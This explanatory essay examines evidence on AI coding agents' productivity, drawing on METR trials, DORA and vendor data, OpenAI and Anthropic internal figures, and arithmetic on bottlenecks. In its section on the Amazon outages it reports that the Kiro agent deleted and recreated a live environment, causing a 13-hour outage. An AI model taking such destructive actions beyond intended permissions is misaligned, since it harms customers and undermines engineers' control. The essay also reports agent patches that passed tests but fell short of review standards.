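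Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of them and 70 percent on the other four. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 13.2, a saving of 34 percent. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10 percent.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low and that developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives the overall speedup as 6 percent and tries to allow for tasks and developers missing from the trial. With assumptions chosen to give a high figure, the estimate rises to about 20 percent. The true effect on the most enthusiastic users could be larger still, because the trial has little data on them. Some developers worked on something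 else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

### More changes, and more of them failing

Companies can count code changes without asking anyone how long the work took. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's developers merged more than twice as many changes into the shared code each month as before. Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls, including its testing and its ability to undo faulty releases.

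Most of the broader figures come from vendors with a commercial interest in the results. CircleCI (2026), whose platform builds and tests code automatically, analysed 28 million automated runs at more than 22,000 organisations in September 2025. Average daily runs had grown 59 percent in a year, but the median team's daily runs had grown only 4 percent. The busiest 5 percent of teams had nearly doubled their runs, which pulled up the average. Even for those teams, more runs do not necessarily mean more finished work, because an agent that needs five attempts to fix a bug may trigger five runs.

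Navigara, which sells analysis of programmers' output, studied 676 developers at six technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Lupa.cz's *Vývojáři díky AI píšou dvakrát víc kódu* cites the firm's finding that output rose 116 percent over five quarters, with a sharp jump in early 2026. Output rose 98 percent among the 418 developers who were present throughout, so little of the increase came from new staff. Navigara warns that its measure does not show whether customers got anything of value, and says that senior developers still spend most of their time maintaining old systems.

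Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, also from a vendor, says that AI assistants led to 21 percent more completed tasks and 98 percent more merged changes, while measures of organisation-wide delivery stayed flat. These figures imply 64 percent more merged changes per completed task. Developers may have split their work into smaller changes, or needed more changes to finish each task.

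DORA, which Google runs, is less tied to a single product, although Google also sells AI. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) links AI use with faster delivery of changes to users (higher throughput) and with more of those changes failing or needing urgent repair (higher instability). According to RedMonk (2025), AI use was linked with lower throughput the year before, and with higher instability in both years. DORA's statistical analysis compares people with similar traits and workplaces, but it cannot rule out that pressure to deliver leads teams both to adopt more AI and to break more things. It also relies on people's reports about their own work, and METR's first trial gives good reason to doubt such reports.

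DORA published a further report in 2026 on whether AI pays for itself. According to @IT, DORA expects productivity to dip at first while staff learn the tools, spend more time checking code, and run into bottlenecks in testing and approval. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that in DORA's financial model, the share of changes that fail rises from 5 to 6 percent after a company adopts AI. A team that also doubles its releases from 100 to 200 a month would go from five failures a month to twelve.

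The same blog post attributes two more alarming figures to the report: a 242 percent rise in incidents per proposed change and a rise of nearly 60 percent in monthly incidents. Both can be true of the same teams only if the number of proposed changes fell by more than half, which contradicts everything else the post says about output. The figures may describe different groups or averages, and they are poor evidence of how much less reliable software has become.

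### Patches that pass tests but not review

Finished work increases less than the amount of code, partly because projects require more than code that passes tests. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a requested change in the projects from their first trial. But the agents typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer still had to do more work before merging the code.

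METR later asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In March 2026 it reported that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some human fixes. The test scores therefore overstated how much of the work was ready to use. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments as a human contributor would, so they might have been able to finish the work with feedback.

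### The Amazon outages

Failures do more damage when an agent can change a system that customers are using. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a service that shows customers what they are spending, and Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

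Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only one service in part of China, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage involving AI. It also began requiring a second person's review before engineers could access live systems.

The dispute resumed in March, when the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's retail business had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. One outage had kept shoppers from completing purchases for about six hours. The newspaper cited an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI.

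Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion, and an engineer with the same permissions would probably have looked for a less drastic repair. Companies already restrict what their staff can do because people also delete things by mistake. But an agent works faster and may take an unusual step without seeking a second opinion, so loose permissions that caused little trouble with human staff become more dangerous. A few incidents at one company cannot show whether agents cause more outages per change than people do, and Amazon has not published the figures needed to make that comparison.

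### Inside the AI laboratories

AI companies have the newest models, the most computing power and staff who are keen to use both. If agents have transformed software work anywhere, it should be there. Although the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help doubled to 46 percent between March and October 2026, success depended heavily on the kind of work:

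| Work given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents did worst at writing complex software that other people depend on, the closest of these tasks to ordinary software engineering. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that some seemingly finished assignments contained mistakes that took people substantial work to correct. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better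 models may not explain all of the rise since March.

OpenAI's researchers clearly value the agents. In October, the median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed that developers can be very wrong about their own speed.

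OpenAI's overall progress has changed much less than its use of agents. Between May and October, the combined time that agents worked per researcher grew about 11-fold, from about 4 hours a day to about 46. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The two estimates cover different periods, and the index may not yet reflect the full benefit of agents because research they helped with in October will mostly affect later models.

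METR found a larger effect at Anthropic, where it examined internal data from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but with great uncertainty.

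In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. For example, if half of the work that determines progress became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, overall progress would be about 1.8 times as fast.

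METR's estimate has other weaknesses. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

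Even if METR is right, doubling the pace of AI research is different from doubling software productivity. Much of the benefit to researchers comes from running and analysing more experiments, which has no close equivalent for a clinic that needs a booking system. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people and only rarely by contributing on its own.

### Why faster coding speeds up delivery so little

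If a share c of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays the same, total productivity rises by a factor of

gain = 1 / (1 − c + c/k)

If coding takes 30 percent of the effort on a project and becomes ten times faster, a 100-hour project needs 3 hours of coding and the same 70 hours of other work. The total falls to 73 hours, a gain of about 1.37 times (100/73). Even instant coding would raise the gain to only 1.43 times, by the same arithmetic that Brooks applied to earlier tools.

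The other 70 hours may also grow. Suppose 55 of them go to testing, review and maintenance, and 15 to deciding what to build. Faster coding saves 27 hours, but the team may now have more code to check and more mistakes to repair. If testing, review and maintenance take 49 percent longer as a result, the entire saving disappears. Something similar happened on a small scale in METR's first trial, where checking and correcting the AI's code helped cancel out the time it saved.

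Delivery can stay flat even if the labour per change falls. If a team's reviewers can approve ten changes a day, the team will deliver at most ten a day, however many its developers write. If developers double their output from nine changes a day to 18, deliveries rise only from nine to ten and the backlog grows by eight a day. To deliver more, the company can hire more reviewers, let agents do some of the reviewing or approve changes with less scrutiny. The last option is the easiest and may be one reason DORA finds higher throughput and higher instability together.

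Developers may also do less important tasks because AI does them quickly, even though those tasks would not have been worth doing by hand. For this reason, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and gains in value in a May survey. A developer who makes five charts in an afternoon instead of one has become five times faster at making charts, but the four extra charts may be worth very little.

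### If agents also test, review and maintain

The gain from faster coding is small only if people keep doing everything else at the old speed. The table shows what happens to the same 100 hours of human work if testing takes 20 hours, review 10 and maintenance 25, and each in turn also becomes ten times faster.

| Work that becomes ten times faster | Hours left | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73 | 1.4 times |
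| Coding and testing | 55 | 1.8 times |
| Coding, testing and review | 46 | 2.2 times |
| Coding, testing, review and maintenance | 23.5 | 4.3 times |
| All four, with no human time at all | 15 | 6.7 times |

Speeding up maintenance alone would have raised productivity by 29 percent. The same improvement almost doubles productivity if it comes after the other work has been sped up, because maintenance is by then more than half of the remaining work. Disappointing results from tools that mainly help with coding are therefore compatible with much larger gains later. But agents would first have to do the work other than coding well enough that people did not need to repeat it, and maintenance benchmarks suggest that they cannot yet do so reliably.

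Grady Booch, a software engineer who helped create a widely used notation for designing programs, expects coding agents to take over much routine coding while engineers continue to balance technical, economic and ethical demands. In interviews in early 2026, he described agents as the latest in a long series of steps up in abstraction, comparable to the arrival of compilers, after which programmers went on to build larger systems. He dismissed Dario Amodei's forecasts that AI would soon do most or all of a software engineer's job.

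Agents do more than compilers, but people can't trust them as much. A compiler translates exact instructions without deciding what the program should do, whereas an agent fills the gaps in a vague request, chooses a design and tests the result. Booch's history of rising abstraction is therefore little evidence of how much design work agents could take over. Programmers rarely read a compiler's output, because it almost always does exactly what they wrote. They can't yet rely on an agent's code in the same way, so they spend many of the hours that agents save on checking it.

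Gary Marcus doubts that coding agents are reliable or can handle long projects, and experience at OpenAI supports him for now. Its researchers told the company that agents were still worse than people at choosing promising directions and judging code quality, and people came up with most of the central ideas behind its latest models. But agents there have also become much better at tasks of four to eight hours, so task length is becoming less of an obstacle. One researcher who believed he was still better than the models at picking ideas was not at all sure this would last.

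Both arguments are compatible with continued progress. In its September report, OpenAI expected hard-to-automate tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and possibly slow progress, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The hours people spend checking, correcting and making decisions on each finished project would therefore be a better guide to autonomy than the share of code that AI writes. If agents wrote all the code and those hours stayed the same, Booch and Marcus would be right about what matters most in the job. If the hours kept falling without a rise in failures, the limits they describe would be weakening.
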